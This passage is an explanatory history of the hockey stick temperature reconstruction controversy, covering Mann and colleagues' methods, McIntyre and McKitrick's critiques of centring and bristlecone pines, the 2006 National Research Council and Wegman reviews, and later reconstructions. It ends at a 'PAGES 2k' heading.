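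Sensitivity and tropical warming are also only loosely connected. In *Natural variations help resolve a climate puzzle* (2021), a release about the 2021 paper, Po-Chedley said models with both high and low sensitivity could match the satellites. A stronger hotspot puts more water vapour in the upper troposphere, which adds to the warming, but it also sends more heat to space, which reduces it. Models with more of one effect tend to have more of the other, with a correlation of −0.85 in an analysis Spencer cites. A model that exaggerates the hotspot therefore exaggerates both effects, and the errors partly cancel at the surface.

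Critics have a stronger case against particular models. Several of the latest models have climate sensitivities above the IPCC's likely range, and Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues agree that this makes them overestimate past warming. An average that includes those models is a poor forecast of tropical temperatures. But a natural slowdown in the Pacific would be no reason to expect less warming in future, and Po-Chedley and colleagues warn that periods of faster warming may follow.

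## 1998 to 2005: the hockey stick reconstruction and its critics

In April 1998 *Nature* published *Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries*, a temperature history of the Northern Hemisphere back to 1400. Michael Mann and Raymond Bradley, climate scientists at the University of Massachusetts, wrote it with Malcolm Hughes, a tree-ring specialist at the University of Arizona. They found that almost every year before 1900 had been cooler than the twentieth-century average. A year later they extended the temperature curve back to the year 1000. The longer curve slopes gently down for 900 years and then turns sharply up, so it became known as the "hockey stick".

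The satellite teams disagreed about how to join records from nine instruments of the same type, whereas Mann and colleagues had to combine hundreds of records of several types. Much of the dispute concerned how they summarized the North American tree rings and whether they should have included one group of pines.

### From tree rings to hemispheric temperature

The 1998 reconstruction used up to 415 records. About nine in ten were tree-ring series, and the rest included ice cores, corals and long thermometer and rainfall records. Many of the trees were clustered in North America, which would have outweighed other regions if every site had counted separately. Mann and colleagues therefore replaced the densest groups of sites with a few principal components each, which left 112 series. A principal component is a weighted sum of the series in a group. The first component captures as much of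 the group's variation as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

They also applied principal component analysis to thermometer readings from 1,082 points around the globe. The leading pattern was a general warming, which accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the hemisphere's average temperature.

The next step was calibration. For 1902 to 1980, Mann and colleagues wrote each proxy series as a weighted sum of the temperature patterns:

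y_p(t) = G_p1·u₁(t) + G_p2·u₂(t) + …

Here y_p(t) is the value of proxy p in year t, u₁(t) is the strength of the first temperature pattern in that year, and the G's are fixed weights chosen to minimize the misfit. For earlier years they knew the proxies and the weights but not the pattern strengths, so they looked for the strengths that best fitted all the proxies at once. These gave a temperature map for each year, which they averaged over the hemisphere.

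The method assumes that the temperature patterns of the twentieth century also existed in earlier centuries. It can use trees that don't respond to local temperature. For example, a pine that depends on rainfall could still be useful if El Niño affects both the local rain and the hemisphere's temperature.

The number of available proxy series falls from 112 for 1820 to 57 for 1600 and 22 for 1400. With 22 series, Mann and colleagues could recover only the leading temperature pattern, which gives a hemispheric average but no useful map.

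To test the result, they held back thermometer readings from 1854 to 1901 and compared them with the reconstruction. Their main score was the reduction of error, or RE:

RE = 1 − Σ(T − T̂)² / ΣT²

T and T̂ are the measured and reconstructed temperatures, relative to the 1902–1980 average. A perfect reconstruction has an RE of 1, and guessing the 1902–1980 average every year gives an RE of 0. The network of 22 series had an RE of 0.51.

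Mann and colleagues calculated the error bars by measuring how far the reconstruction differed from thermometer readings between 1902 and 1980, the calibration period, and assuming that the errors were random and equally large in earlier centuries. The errors were larger when the reconstruction used fewer proxies, so the bars are wider for earlier centuries, which have fewer. They concluded with about 99.7 per cent certainty that 1990, 1995 and 1997 had each been warmer than any other year since 1400. That figure is too high, because it doesn't allow for the possibility that the trees responded differently to temperature in 1400.

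### The extension to the year 1000

Mann, Bradley and Hughes were more cautious in *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium: Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations* (1999). Only 12 series reached back to the year 1000. Three of these were principal components of 28 North American tree-ring series, and the reconstruction had no skill without the first component. Mann and his colleagues also found that slow changes were harder to recover than they had assumed, so they widened the error bars.

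They concluded that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year. They estimated that the warmest decade before the twentieth century, 1166 to 1175, was 0.11 °C above the 1902–1980 average. The decade from 1989 to 1998 was 0.45 °C above it, a difference of nearly two standard errors. The warmest earlier year, 1249, was 0.27 °C above the average, compared with 0.78 °C for 1998. But the proxy reconstruction stops in 1980, so these comparisons are between modern thermometer readings and medieval temperatures estimated from tree rings and ice cores.

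In 2001 the IPCC adopted both conclusions in its *Summary for Policymakers*, also calling them "likely", and printed the graph there and in several other parts of its report. The graph became the best-known picture of global warming and made a much stronger impression than the caveats in the 1999 paper.

### Errors in the data

Stephen McIntyre, who worked in mineral exploration, asked Mann for the proxy data in 2003, and an associate of Mann's sent him a file. McIntyre noticed that the leading principal component of a group of tree-ring series from Texas and Mexico explained only 6 per cent of their variation, a suspiciously low share. Moving the series by one year raised the figure, so someone had probably copied them into the wrong row.

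*Corrections to the Mann et. al. (1998) Proxy Data Base* (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2003) listed many more errors. Eighteen series seemed to be a year out of place, at least 13 had a value for 1980 copied from another series, and 19 had filled-in values. A rainfall record from Paris had the coordinates of a place near Boston. After correcting and updating the data and recalculating the principal components, McIntyre and McKitrick found that the early fifteenth century was warmer than any part of the twentieth.

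Mann and colleagues published a correction in *Nature* in July 2004. Their original list of data series included 34 that they had not used and left out two that they had used. They said that none of the errors affected their results.

Most of the errors turned out to be unimportant. McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *The M&M Critique of the MBH98 Northern Hemisphere Climate Index*, traced the whole difference between the two curves to two of the 22 series that reach back to 1400. One was a record of cedars on the Gaspé Peninsula in Quebec, and the other was the first principal component of the North American tree rings.

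The Gaspé cedar record contains only one tree until 1421 and two until 1447. It begins in 1404, too late for the network that starts in 1400, so Mann and colleagues filled in 1400 to 1403 with the 1404 value. They did this for no other series. They also used the cedars twice, once separately and once within the North American group. Removing the record warms the reconstruction for 1400 to 1449 by about 0.05 °C on average. The dispute over the North American component was more serious.

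### Centring on the twentieth century

Analysts normally subtract each series' average over the whole record before running a principal component analysis. Mann and colleagues instead subtracted the average for 1902 to 1980. McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, showed that this favours series that rise or fall late in the record.

Consider two series of ten values each, and let the last two values be the calibration period. Series A alternates between +1 and −1. Series B is 0 for eight steps and 2 for the last two, so its overall average is 0.4. The variation of a series is the sum of its squared distances from the value subtracted:

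| Average subtracted | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 10 × 1² = 10 | 8 × 0.4² + 2 × 1.6² = 6.4 |
| Last two values | 10 × 1² = 10 | 8 × 2² + 2 × 0² = 32 |

The two series are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is the one with the larger sum. With normal centring, that is A, the series without a trend. With centring on the last two values, it is B, because its eight early values then count as large departures. A series that ended at −2 would gain as much from this centring.

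McIntyre and McKitrick then tested the method on noise. They generated 70 random series, each 581 years long, which had no underlying trend but varied as slowly as the real tree rings, and repeated this 10,000 times. They counted the first component as a hockey stick if its average for 1902 to 1980 differed from its overall average by at least one standard deviation. The 1998 method produced a hockey stick in more than 99 per cent of the runs, compared with 15.3 per cent for normal centring. About half pointed downwards, but this makes no difference because calibration flips any series that runs opposite to temperature.

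In another test they widened the early fifteenth-century rings at 50 of the 70 real sites, as if the trees there had grown faster. Under the 1998 method, the first component went down for those years, so the extra growth would have lowered the reconstructed temperatures.

These experiments prove that the method was biased, but not that the published component was an artefact. The real trees shared a much stronger pattern than the noise did. The first component explained 38 per cent of the variation in the real tree rings. In the simulations it typically explained 13 per cent and exceeded 23 per cent only once in a hundred runs.

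Mann's side called the centring claim false on RealClimate (2004), the blog Mann had helped to found, and Mann repeated this in *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005).

Peter Huybers, of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, found fault with both sides. Huybers (2005), in *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”*, confirmed the bias with his own simulations. But McIntyre and McKitrick had centred the series without scaling them to equal variance, so series that naturally vary a lot counted for more. Huybers saw no good reason for this, since the variance of a tree-ring series had no meaningful relationship with the variance of the local temperature. He calculated the first component in three ways and measured how far its 1902–1980 average stood above its overall average, in standard deviations:

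| Treatment of the 70 series | Size of the late rise |
|---|---|
| Mann and colleagues: centred and scaled on 1902–1980 | 1.6 |
| McIntyre and McKitrick: centred on the whole record, not scaled | 0.3 |
| Huybers: centred and scaled on the whole record | 0.8 |

By this measure, half of the rise came from the method, but McIntyre and McKitrick's alternative removed too much of it. Huybers's version also closely matched the simple average of the 70 series. That average hardly changed however the series were treated, and he suggested that future studies might do better to use averages.

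### The bristlecone pines

Because of the biased centring, 15 of the 70 North American sites accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the first component. All 15 were high-altitude stands of bristlecone pines or the closely related foxtail pines in the western United States. The most heavily weighted, Sheep Mountain in California, had 390 times the weight of the least weighted site.

When McIntyre and McKitrick centred the series normally, the pines' pattern moved from the first component to the fourth, which explained less than 8 per cent of the variation. Mann and colleagues had kept only two components for the years after 1400. With normal centring and two components, the pines drop out and the fifteenth century appears warm. With five components, as Mann and colleagues proposed in reply, the pines and the hockey stick both return. McIntyre and McKitrick pointed out that the two sides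 agreed on this arithmetic. They disagreed about whether the pines belonged in the reconstruction.

Critics had good reasons to question the pines as a record of temperature, even without knowing what had made them grow. Donald Graybill, who had collected most of the samples, and Sherwood Idso had concluded in 1993 that the pines' recent growth was too fast for temperature to explain. They thought the trees were responding to extra carbon dioxide. Hughes himself, in a later paper with another colleague, called the growth a "mystery". McIntyre and McKitrick added other possible causes, including rainfall and nineteenth-century sheep that ate the competing grass. The sheep explanation was a guess, and an ecologist they consulted knew of no study that had tested it.

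Mann and colleagues had acknowledged the problem in 1999. For the reconstruction back to 1000, they compared the growth of the pines with that of trees at the northern treeline. The two matched well until about 1800. They attributed the later divergence to carbon dioxide and removed it from the pine record. McIntyre and McKitrick objected that most of this correction fell in the nineteenth century and levelled off in the twentieth, when carbon dioxide was rising fastest. Mann and colleagues had suggested that the effect might saturate, but they presented this as speculation. They did not correct the 1998 reconstruction in this way.

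Mann and colleagues had written in 1998 that the long-term trend was fairly robust to including or excluding tree rings, and in 1999 that their results after 1400 did not depend on a single series. McIntyre and McKitrick found a folder labelled "CENSORED" on Mann's public file server, containing a calculation that left out 20 tree-ring sites, mostly bristlecone pines. They said it showed that the fifteenth-century result depended on those trees, and argued that Mann and colleagues should have reported it. The criticism is fair, because readers needed that result to judge the claim of robustness.

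### The test against early thermometers

McIntyre and McKitrick also challenged the evidence that the reconstruction was accurate. For the 1400 network, Mann and colleagues had published only the RE statistic. McIntyre and McKitrick rebuilt the calculation and found that the squared correlation with thermometer readings, r², was 0.02 for 1854 to 1901, which meant that the reconstruction tracked almost none of the year-to-year variation in temperature.

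A reconstruction can have a good RE and a negligible r² if it gets the average right but the individual years wrong. The hemisphere was about 0.19 °C cooler in 1854–1901 than in 1902–1980. Reproducing that difference raises a reconstruction's RE but does not affect its r². The scores that Wahl and Ammann later published for their rebuilt version of the reconstruction imply that a flat line at the correct average for 1854–1901 would have an RE of about 0.57, higher than their version's 0.48.

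The reconstruction's good RE score depends largely on the difference between two averages, which a random series can match by luck. Mann and colleagues had treated any RE above 0 as significant at the 99 per cent level. McIntyre and McKitrick used the hockey sticks they had made from noise to set the threshold at 0.59, and the reconstruction scored below it.

Huybers found an error in this calculation. McIntyre and McKitrick had not scaled their random series to vary as much as the thermometer record, which is a step in the 1998 method. When he added the step, the threshold went back to about 0. Climate Audit's *Reply to Huybers #1* (2005) announced that the same journal had accepted a reply from McIntyre and McKitrick, so the argument over the threshold continued, though the low r² did not depend on the threshold.

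### What changes when the method is corrected

Eugene Wahl, of Alfred University, and Caspar Ammann, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, wrote their own version of the 1998 method and changed one element at a time. In *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures* (2007), they confirmed the low correlation, with an r² of 0.018 for the 1400 network. They argued that r² was the wrong test because the dispute concerned averages over decades rather than single years. That is a reasonable defence of the claim about the 1990s, but not of the claim that 1998 was the warmest single year.

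Their RE scores for 1854 to 1901 show which versions work:

| Version | 1400–1449 network | 1450–1499 network |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, as rebuilt | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Without Gaspé cedars | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Without cedars, normal centring | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without cedars or pines, normal centring | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| All series used separately, no tree-ring components | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| All series used separately, without pines | 0.06 | 0.10 |
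| McIntyre and McKitrick's 2003 version, as rebuilt | −0.57 | −2.71 |

Correcting the centring raised the reconstructed temperatures for the fifteenth century by only about 0.05 °C. With the cedar data also removed, the warmest year of that century was 0.26 °C above the 1902–1980 average, about 0.6 °C below the warmest years of the late twentieth century. The hockey stick shape also remained when Wahl and Ammann used every series separately instead of tree-ring components. The IPCC accepted this in its 2007 report. It conceded that the centring criticism "may have some theoretical foundation" but called the effect very small, in a passage quoted in Hot Topic's *Hit somebody! (The hockey song)*.

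Removing the pines matters more, though only for the earliest years. From 1450 the reconstruction scores about as well without them, and the late fifteenth century becomes about 0.13 °C warmer, still well below recent temperatures. For 1400 to 1449, the version with normal centring and no pines fails the test. Wahl and Ammann concluded that the pines must contain real information about climate, because including them improves the score.

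The score supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because a series scores well mainly by being lower in the late nineteenth century than in the twentieth. Ring widths from pines that grew faster because of carbon dioxide would follow the same pattern, so they could improve the score without recording temperature.

The failure without the pines doesn't support a warm fifteenth century either. McIntyre and McKitrick's 2003 version does worse than a constant guess, and part of its warmth came from omitting a step in which Mann and colleagues had rescaled the reconstructed temperature patterns to vary as much as the measured ones. When Wahl and Ammann left out the cedars and pines, the early fifteenth century peaked at 0.53 °C above the 1902–1980 average without the rescaling and about 0.35 °C with it. McIntyre complained on Climate Audit of disinformation about their "supposed"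 reconstruction, saying they had meant to test the method, not to offer a rival history. But their 2003 abstract had called the warm fifteenth century its "major finding".

The 1998 result therefore holds up well from 1450 onwards, but before that it depends on the bristlecone pines. Wahl and Ammann did not test the years from 1000 to 1399, for which Mann and colleagues had found that everything depended on one North American component. Bristlecone pines dominate that component even with normal centring, because they make up most of the North American sites that go back that far. The claim about the whole millennium, which the IPCC made famous, had the weakest support.

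### Whether the method flattens the past

In 2004, the German climate scientist Hans von Storch and his colleagues published a separate criticism in *Science*. They used a climate model's simulation of the past thousand years, in which they knew the true temperature everywhere. They took the simulated temperatures at the places where real proxies exist, added noise to imitate the imperfections of tree rings, and applied a version of the 1998 method. The resulting reconstruction showed smaller temperature swings than the simulation, and they concluded that real past swings might have been at least twice as large as the published curves showed.

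Noise has this effect because the method cannot separate it from temperature. Suppose a proxy is the sum of temperature and noise, which vary equally during calibration. The proxy then has twice the variance of temperature, so it must be multiplied by 1/√2, or 0.71, to match the spread of the thermometer record. Over a century the noise averages out, but the temperature signal is still multiplied by 0.71, so a century that was 1 °C colder than the calibration period appears only 0.71 °C colder.

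Wahl, Ammann and a colleague answered in 2006 that von Storch's group had applied the method incorrectly by removing the warming trend from the data before calibrating, which Mann and colleagues had not done. Removing the trend makes the flattening worse because it takes away temperature variation and leaves the noise. If the trend accounts for three-quarters of the temperature variance in the example, the factor falls from 0.71 to √(0.25/1.25), or 0.45. Von Storch's group replied that the method still lost variability when they kept the trend.

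Wahl and Ammann estimated the loss in the real reconstruction from its error in the average for 1854 to 1901. They put the loss at no more than about 0.04 °C for any period and described this as a possible lower limit. Those 48 years were only slightly cooler than the calibration period, so they are a poor test of how the method handles a much colder century.

Flattening does little to support the idea that the medieval period was warmer than today. It shrinks departures from the 1902–1980 average, and in the 1999 reconstruction the medieval peaks were already close to that average. Doubling the 0.11 °C departure for 1166 to 1175 gives 0.22 °C, only half the value for the 1990s. Correcting for flattening would change the cold centuries more. If they were much colder than the hockey stick shows, the climate varied more before industrialization than the graph suggested.

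### The fight over data and code

McIntyre and McKitrick thanked Mann in their 2003 paper for supplying the data, but by then he had stopped answering. In an email that later leaked, Mann (2003) told McIntyre that he was too busy to answer further inquiries and that other researchers had managed with the published information.

After the 2003 paper, more of the material became public, including the program for the tree-ring components, in which McIntyre and McKitrick found the unusual centring. They complained that Mann and colleagues had claimed to use "conventional" principal component analysis. The 1998 article uses that word for the analysis of the thermometer data, but it does not explain how Mann and colleagues centred the tree-ring data, so readers could not have discovered the bias without the code.

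Mann and colleagues still withheld the rest of the program and the detailed results for 1400 to 1450. McIntyre and McKitrick appealed unsuccessfully to *Nature* and to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work. *Nature* also rejected their critique of the 1998 article. Mann and his co-authors called the criticisms "without merit" in their reply for the journal.

Wahl and Ammann later matched the original curve closely without the missing program, using the published descriptions, the archived data and Mann's answers to a few questions. Much of that archive had become public only because McIntyre and McKitrick complained. McIntyre and McKitrick published their own code, which let Huybers find the scaling step missing from their significance test. They also argued that several other reconstructions were harder to check than Mann's. One researcher told them, after more than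 20 requests, that he could not find the original versions of his data.

In June 2005 Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes to demand their data, their code and an account of their funding. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, objected that Barton seemed to be trying to intimidate scientists. Mann released the main program that summer, and the data and code are now in a public archive, Mann, Bradley and Hughes's *Supplementary data, code, and information*. The quarrel between the two committees led to two reviews of the hockey stick, one by the National Research Council and one by a team under the statistician Edward Wegman.

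## The 2006 reviews for Congress and the reconstructions made since

Ed Whitfield, who chaired the investigations subcommittee of Joe Barton's committee, signed the June 2005 letters with him. The two men asked each of the three scientists eight sets of questions. One question was whether Mann had calculated the squared correlation for the fifteenth century and what the result was, according to *Unprecedented*, a 2005 news report from the American Institute of Physics. The question was fair because Mann and colleagues had not published the result. But Sherwood Boehlert replied that Congress had better ways to understand a scientific dispute, such as asking the National Academy of Sciences for a review.

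Boehlert then requested one himself. The National Research Council appointed a committee under Gerald North, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, and the committee reported on 22 June 2006. Barton's staff approached Edward Wegman, a statistician at George Mason University, who recruited David Scott of Rice University and Yasmin Said of Johns Hopkins University. They reported on 14 July.

| | North's committee | Wegman's team |
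|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess all large-scale reconstructions of the past 2,000 years and their importance to climate science | Check McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms of the 1998 and 1999 papers |
| Members | 12, mostly climate and earth scientists, with two statisticians | 3 statisticians |
| Evidence | Published research, plus briefings and written contributions from more than two dozen people | Papers from both sides, Mann's written answers to Barton, and a rerun of the critics' calculations |
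| Outside review | 13 named reviewers and two overseers | Colleagues whom Wegman asked informally |

North's committee included John Christy of the UAH satellite team and John Wallace, who had chaired the 2000 panel on satellite temperatures. Peter Huybers, who had criticized both sides of the hockey stick dispute, was one of the reviewers. Mann and McIntyre both spoke to the committee. Neither North's committee nor Wegman's team made a new reconstruction, but the committee could compare the hockey stick with later work by other teams. Wegman's team could judge a calculation wrong without considering what past temperatures had been.

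### Confidence by period

In the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), North's committee expressed high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. Several kinds of evidence agree for those centuries, and some, such as borehole temperatures, don't depend on tree rings. Warming at the surface spreads slowly down into the rock, so the temperatures along a hole several hundred metres deep preserve a blurred record of the past few centuries. Scientists convert them to past surface temperatures using the physics of heat flow, so a mistake in tree-ring statistics cannot affect the result.

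The committee had less confidence in reconstructions for 900 to 1600. Fewer than 30 records with yearly dates reach back to 1000, and few of these come from the Southern Hemisphere or the tropics. Many places, though not all, had been warmer in the previous 25 years than in any period of that length since 900. The committee had very little confidence in any estimate of global or hemispheric average temperature before 900.

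Mann and colleagues had claimed that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in a thousand years. North's committee found it "plausible" that the Northern Hemisphere had been warmer in the last few decades than in any comparable period of that millennium. The IPCC had used "likely" for a chance of 66 to 90 per cent, but the committee attached no probability to "plausible" because it thought no one could yet calculate error bars that covered all the uncertainties. The committee clearly meant something weaker than the high confidence it had in the 400-year claim. The available evidence favoured the millennial claim but was too limited to establish it.

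Some of that evidence came from outside the hockey stick papers. None of the large-scale reconstructions the committee compared showed medieval temperatures as high as those of the last few decades. Retreating glaciers had uncovered plant remains from well before the year 1000, which suggests ice had covered those spots through the medieval warm period. Timothy Osborn and Keith Briffa, of the University of East Anglia, had examined 14 temperature-sensitive records from around the hemisphere without converting them into a single temperature curve. They found that unusual warmth was more widespread in the twentieth century than at any other time since 800.

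The committee had "even less confidence" in the claims that the 1990s were the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year. Estimates for short periods have larger errors because there is less averaging, and some proxies don't record changes from one year or decade to the next.

The committee also warned that readers easily misunderstand the error bars on such graphs. The 95 per cent probability applies to each year separately, not to the whole temperature history staying within the band. Even if every range were correct, the true temperature would be above the upper limit in about 25 years out of a thousand. A claim about the warmest year in a millennium therefore needs a wider band than a claim about one particular year.

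### Which criticisms the committee upheld

The committee confirmed McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism of the centring with its own simulation. It generated 50 random series of 600 values, with no common signal, and subtracted from each series the average of its last 100 values. The first principal component then showed a trend that none of the series shared. The committee advised against the method but concluded that the error had not unduly influenced the reconstructed hemispheric temperatures, because researchers who used no principal components had obtained similar curves.

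The bristlecone pines were a larger problem. As these trees age, most of the trunk can die while a narrow band keeps growing, a form called "strip-bark." The committee cited evidence that strip-bark trees respond to extra carbon dioxide, perhaps because it helps them use water more efficiently, and recommended avoiding them in temperature reconstructions. It also found that the 1999 reconstruction's estimates for the period before the sixteenth century depended strongly on data from the Great Basin of the western United States, where the pines grow.

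This upheld one of McIntyre and McKitrick's main objections, but the committee still relied on newer reconstructions to support the millennial claim without showing how they would look without strip-bark trees. It acknowledged that different teams sometimes used the same data, so their results were not fully independent.

On verification, the committee took a position between the two sides. It preferred a score called the coefficient of efficiency:

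CE = 1 − Σ(T − T̂)² / Σ(T − T̄)²

CE differs from RE, the score that Mann and colleagues had published, only in comparing the reconstruction with T̄, the measured average for the test period. This is a stricter benchmark than the calibration-period average that RE uses. Wahl and Ammann's rebuilt version of the hockey stick had CE values from 0.10 down to −0.22, depending on how far back its network of proxies reached. Where CE is near or below zero, the reconstruction tracks temperatures within the test period no better than a flat line.

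McIntyre and McKitrick were therefore right that a good RE was not enough. But the committee did not fully accept their preferred measure, the squared correlation, because a curve can rise and fall perfectly in step with temperature yet be far too high or too low. In one of the committee's examples, a reconstruction with a squared correlation of 1 had a CE of −18.9.

Neither score could settle the dispute over how accurate the reconstruction was across decades and centuries, the periods that mattered most. The committee estimated that the roughly 45 years of thermometer readings used for testing contained only about nine independent pieces of information on changes lasting a decade or more. Critics could show that the reconstruction was poor at individual years, but nobody had enough data to show how good it was over longer periods. The committee found that, in general, the published reconstructions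 had underestimated their uncertainties.

The committee was less direct about data sharing. It wrote that a clear explanation of methods was "mandatory" and that other researchers should have the information they need to reproduce a result. It also noted that intellectual property rights made access to computer code harder to settle. These principles supported McIntyre's requests, but the committee did not rule on whether Mann had acted improperly.

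### The Wegman report

In *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction*, Wegman, Scott and Said called McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms "valid and compelling". They reproduced the critics' main results and concluded that Mann's analysis could not support the claims about the 1990s and 1998. They thought someone without statistical training could easily have overlooked the centring error, and they found no evidence that climate historians worked much with mainstream statisticians. They recommended that the scientists who wrote the underlying papers should not also write the IPCC assessments, and that federally funded researchers should share their code.

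North's committee had already reached similar conclusions about the centring, the 1990s and 1998. The main difference is that Wegman's team did not ask how much the centring error changed the reconstructed temperatures. Wegman told Congress that with proper centring "the hockey stick disappears". It disappears from the first principal component, but Wahl and Ammann had shown, in a paper already in press and cited by North's committee, that correcting the centring alone hardly changes the reconstructed temperatures. RealClimate complained after the first hearing that the discussion had left out the direct implications of the criticism.

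Wegman's team made errors of its own. Its report gives the centring period as 1902 to 1995 instead of 1902 to 1980. It also printed twelve hockey sticks as examples of what the 1998 method produces from noise. In 2010 an anonymous blogger called Deep Climate traced them to McIntyre's archived code, which had saved the 100 most pronounced shapes from 10,000 simulations. North's committee had confirmed with its own simulation that the method is biased, but the twelve examples made the bias look stronger than it typically was.

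The most unusual part of the report is a social network analysis, which maps who has written papers with whom. Wegman and colleagues counted 43 researchers who had published with Mann. They suggested that studies in the field might therefore be less independent than they looked, and that reviewers might be too close to the people whose work they reviewed.

North answered this at the hearings, transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Questions Surrounding the 'Hockey Stick' Temperature Studies* (2006). He said he would look favourably on a young scientist with 43 collaborators, and that researchers gain recognition by disproving one another's theories. He added that the pioneers of quantum mechanics would probably have formed a similar network.

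A list of co-authors cannot show that they judged one another's work leniently. Shared data is better evidence against independence, because an error in one tree-ring series affects every study that uses it. North agreed with Wegman on this point.

Critics later questioned the Wegman team's independence. DeSmog's *Wegman's Report Highly Politicized* (2010) alleged that Peter Spencer, a Republican staff member, had coached Wegman and that the team had worked closely with McIntyre without contacting Mann's group. Mashey's *Strange Scholarship in the Wegman Report* (2010) said that a Barton staff member had supplied much of the team's source material. DeSmog and Mashey were both campaigning against the report, and Whitfield had told Congress that the team worked completely independently. At the hearing, Barton tried to answer suspicions of bias by asking Wegman to confirm that he had voted for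 Al Gore in 2000, but that vote doesn't address the charge that Wegman heard mainly from one side.

The plagiarism charges had clearer results. SourceWatch's *Wegman Report* describes copying from textbooks and Wikipedia. In 2011 the journal *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis* retracted a 2008 article by Said, Wegman and two colleagues, which had grown out of the network analysis, because it copied passages without credit. George Mason University reprimanded Wegman over the article in 2012. A second university committee found no misconduct in the report to Congress, though it noted extensive paraphrasing of another work. These findings weaken the network analysis, which had no independent confirmation, but don't affect the criticism of the centring, which North's committee had confirmed independently.

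### Two claims of victory

*Nature* reported the National Research Council's findings under the headline *Academy affirms hockey-stick graph*. In *Adventures in social network analysis*, the economist John Q (2006) described them as broadly supportive of Mann and his colleagues. Mongabay's *War of words over new climate change report, ‘hockey stick’ model* (2006) reported that Mann cited the findings in his reply to Wegman.

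Mann's supporters were right that the committee accepted his main conclusion as plausible and that newer research supported it. But "affirms" is too strong, because the committee advised against his principal component method and against using strip-bark trees, and found that he and other researchers had underestimated their uncertainties. It also did not endorse the claims about the 1990s and 1998. The National Academies' press release, *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006), has the 400-year finding in its title, not the thousand-year one.

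The critics had a strong case on the methods. At the hearing North agreed with Wegman about the centring and said their statisticians had no great disagreement. But he added that the criticisms did not show Mann's claims to be wrong, only that they "are not convincing by themselves". Thomas Crowley of Duke University had averaged the proxies without using principal components and got essentially the same answer. When asked about this, Wegman said he had not studied Crowley's paper in detail, but that averaging could produce the same shape if researchers chose suitable proxies, which brought the argument back to the choice of trees.

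Some critics claimed far more than North's findings supported. The Wall Street Journal's *Hockey Stick Hokum*, an editorial published on the day of Wegman's report, argued that there was no reason to believe Mann's graph was right. It also stressed that the IPCC had replaced an older graph with Mann's. Whitfield made the same argument, saying the older graph had clearly shown a medieval period warmer than the late twentieth century. North's committee described that graph, from 1990, as a schematic. The graph was based on the assumption that warm and cold periods in Europe and a few other regions were global, and it did not show the warming after 1975.

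The committee noted that the case for human-caused warming rests mainly on measured greenhouse gases, thermometer readings and the physics of heat in the atmosphere, so it would not change substantially even if the world had been as warm a thousand years ago as it was in 2006. Whitfield claimed that the graph had been important to the arguments for the Kyoto Protocol, but Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that countries had agreed the treaty in 1997, before either hockey stick paper appeared.

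### Trees that stopped following the thermometers

North's committee only briefly discussed another problem, though it could undermine any reconstruction that uses tree rings. Since about 1960, many trees in the far north have grown less, or formed less dense wood, than expected from thermometer readings, which researchers call divergence. If some trees fail to record warmth today, they might also have failed to record it in medieval times, which would make the shaft of the hockey stick too flat.

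The committee listed several possible causes of the divergence. In parts of Alaska, higher temperatures may have dried the soil until water limited growth more than cold did. In Siberia, heavier winter snow may melt later and shorten the growing season. Thinner ozone may also have exposed trees to more ultraviolet light. Trees near the upper treeline in Mongolia and the Alps showed no divergence.

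Edward Cook and colleagues had compared trees north and south of 55 degrees north. The two groups' ring records diverged after about 1950, by more than at any time since 900. The committee took this as a sign that the problem was probably confined to the twentieth century and the far north. This is more reassuring if the cause is recent, such as ozone loss, than if it is heat or drought. Heat or drought could have kept both groups from recording some medieval warmth, and comparing them would not reveal it.

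The way scientists had presented the problem made it more controversial. For a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report, the climatologist Phil Jones replaced the post-1960 values of a diverging tree-ring series with thermometer readings. In an email that leaked in 2009, he described this as a way to "hide the decline". The decline was in the tree-ring series, while measured temperatures were rising. But the graph did not show that the tree rings had stopped tracking temperature, which was a reason to trust the earlier part of the curve less. A British inquiry under Muir Russell concluded in 2010 that the graph was misleading.

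### Reconstructions with and without tree rings

In 2008 Mann and a larger group published a new reconstruction and tested whether its conclusions depended on tree rings. They used 1,209 proxy records and two statistical methods. They concluded that recent warmth in the Northern Hemisphere was unusual for at least 1,300 years, with or without tree rings. Including them allowed the group to extend the claim to 1,700 years, but only with strong caveats.

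McIntyre and McKitrick soon found a flaw in the use of four records from the sediment of one Finnish lake, where farming and building had disturbed the upper layers. The calibration treated this disturbance as a response to warming, which reversed warm and cold in some of the older layers. Mann's group answered that the reconstruction hardly changed without these records, which was true as long as the tree-ring records were kept. When the group left out both the tree-ring records and seven doubtful records, including the Finnish ones, the reconstruction passed its tests at the usual 95 per cent level only back to about 1500. The agreement between the versions with and without tree rings was therefore weaker evidence about medieval times than it had first seemed.

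In 2009 Matthew Salzer, Malcolm Hughes and colleagues reported that bristlecone pines at three high sites had grown faster in the past half-century than in any other 50-year period for 3,700 years. The faster growth occurred only within about 150 metres of the upper treeline. Carbon dioxide levels have risen at all elevations, so they should also have helped trees lower down. Cold limits growth most at the treeline, which makes warming a better explanation. Hughes had co-written the original hockey stick study, but the test was a good one. It weakens the case for excluding all such trees, though it does not show that every strip-bark series is a reliable record of temperature.

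### PAGES 2k

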